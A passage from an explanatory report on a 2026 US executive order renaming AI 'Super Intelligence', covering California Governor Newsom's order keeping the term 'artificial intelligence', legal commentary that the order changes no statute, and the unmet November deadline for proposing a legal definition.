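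California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded the next day by ordering state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". According to Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps 'artificial intelligence' name unchanged*, Newsom accuses the federal government in the order of failing to act on the technology's risks and argues that a new name can't hide this. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* warns of possible complications if federal terms diverge from those in state laws, international standards and companies' compliance programmes.

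The practical effects are small so far. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changes no statute, places no duties on private companies and has no penalties. But it gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence and assess whether it should replace the current definition of AI. A broader or narrower definition could change which products existing laws cover, but only Congress can enact one.

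Congress doesn't appear to have enacted a definition by the deadline. The White House doesn't seem to have published a proposal either, and the order doesn't specify whether it has to. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December that it was still unclear what Congress would do about AI after elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses.
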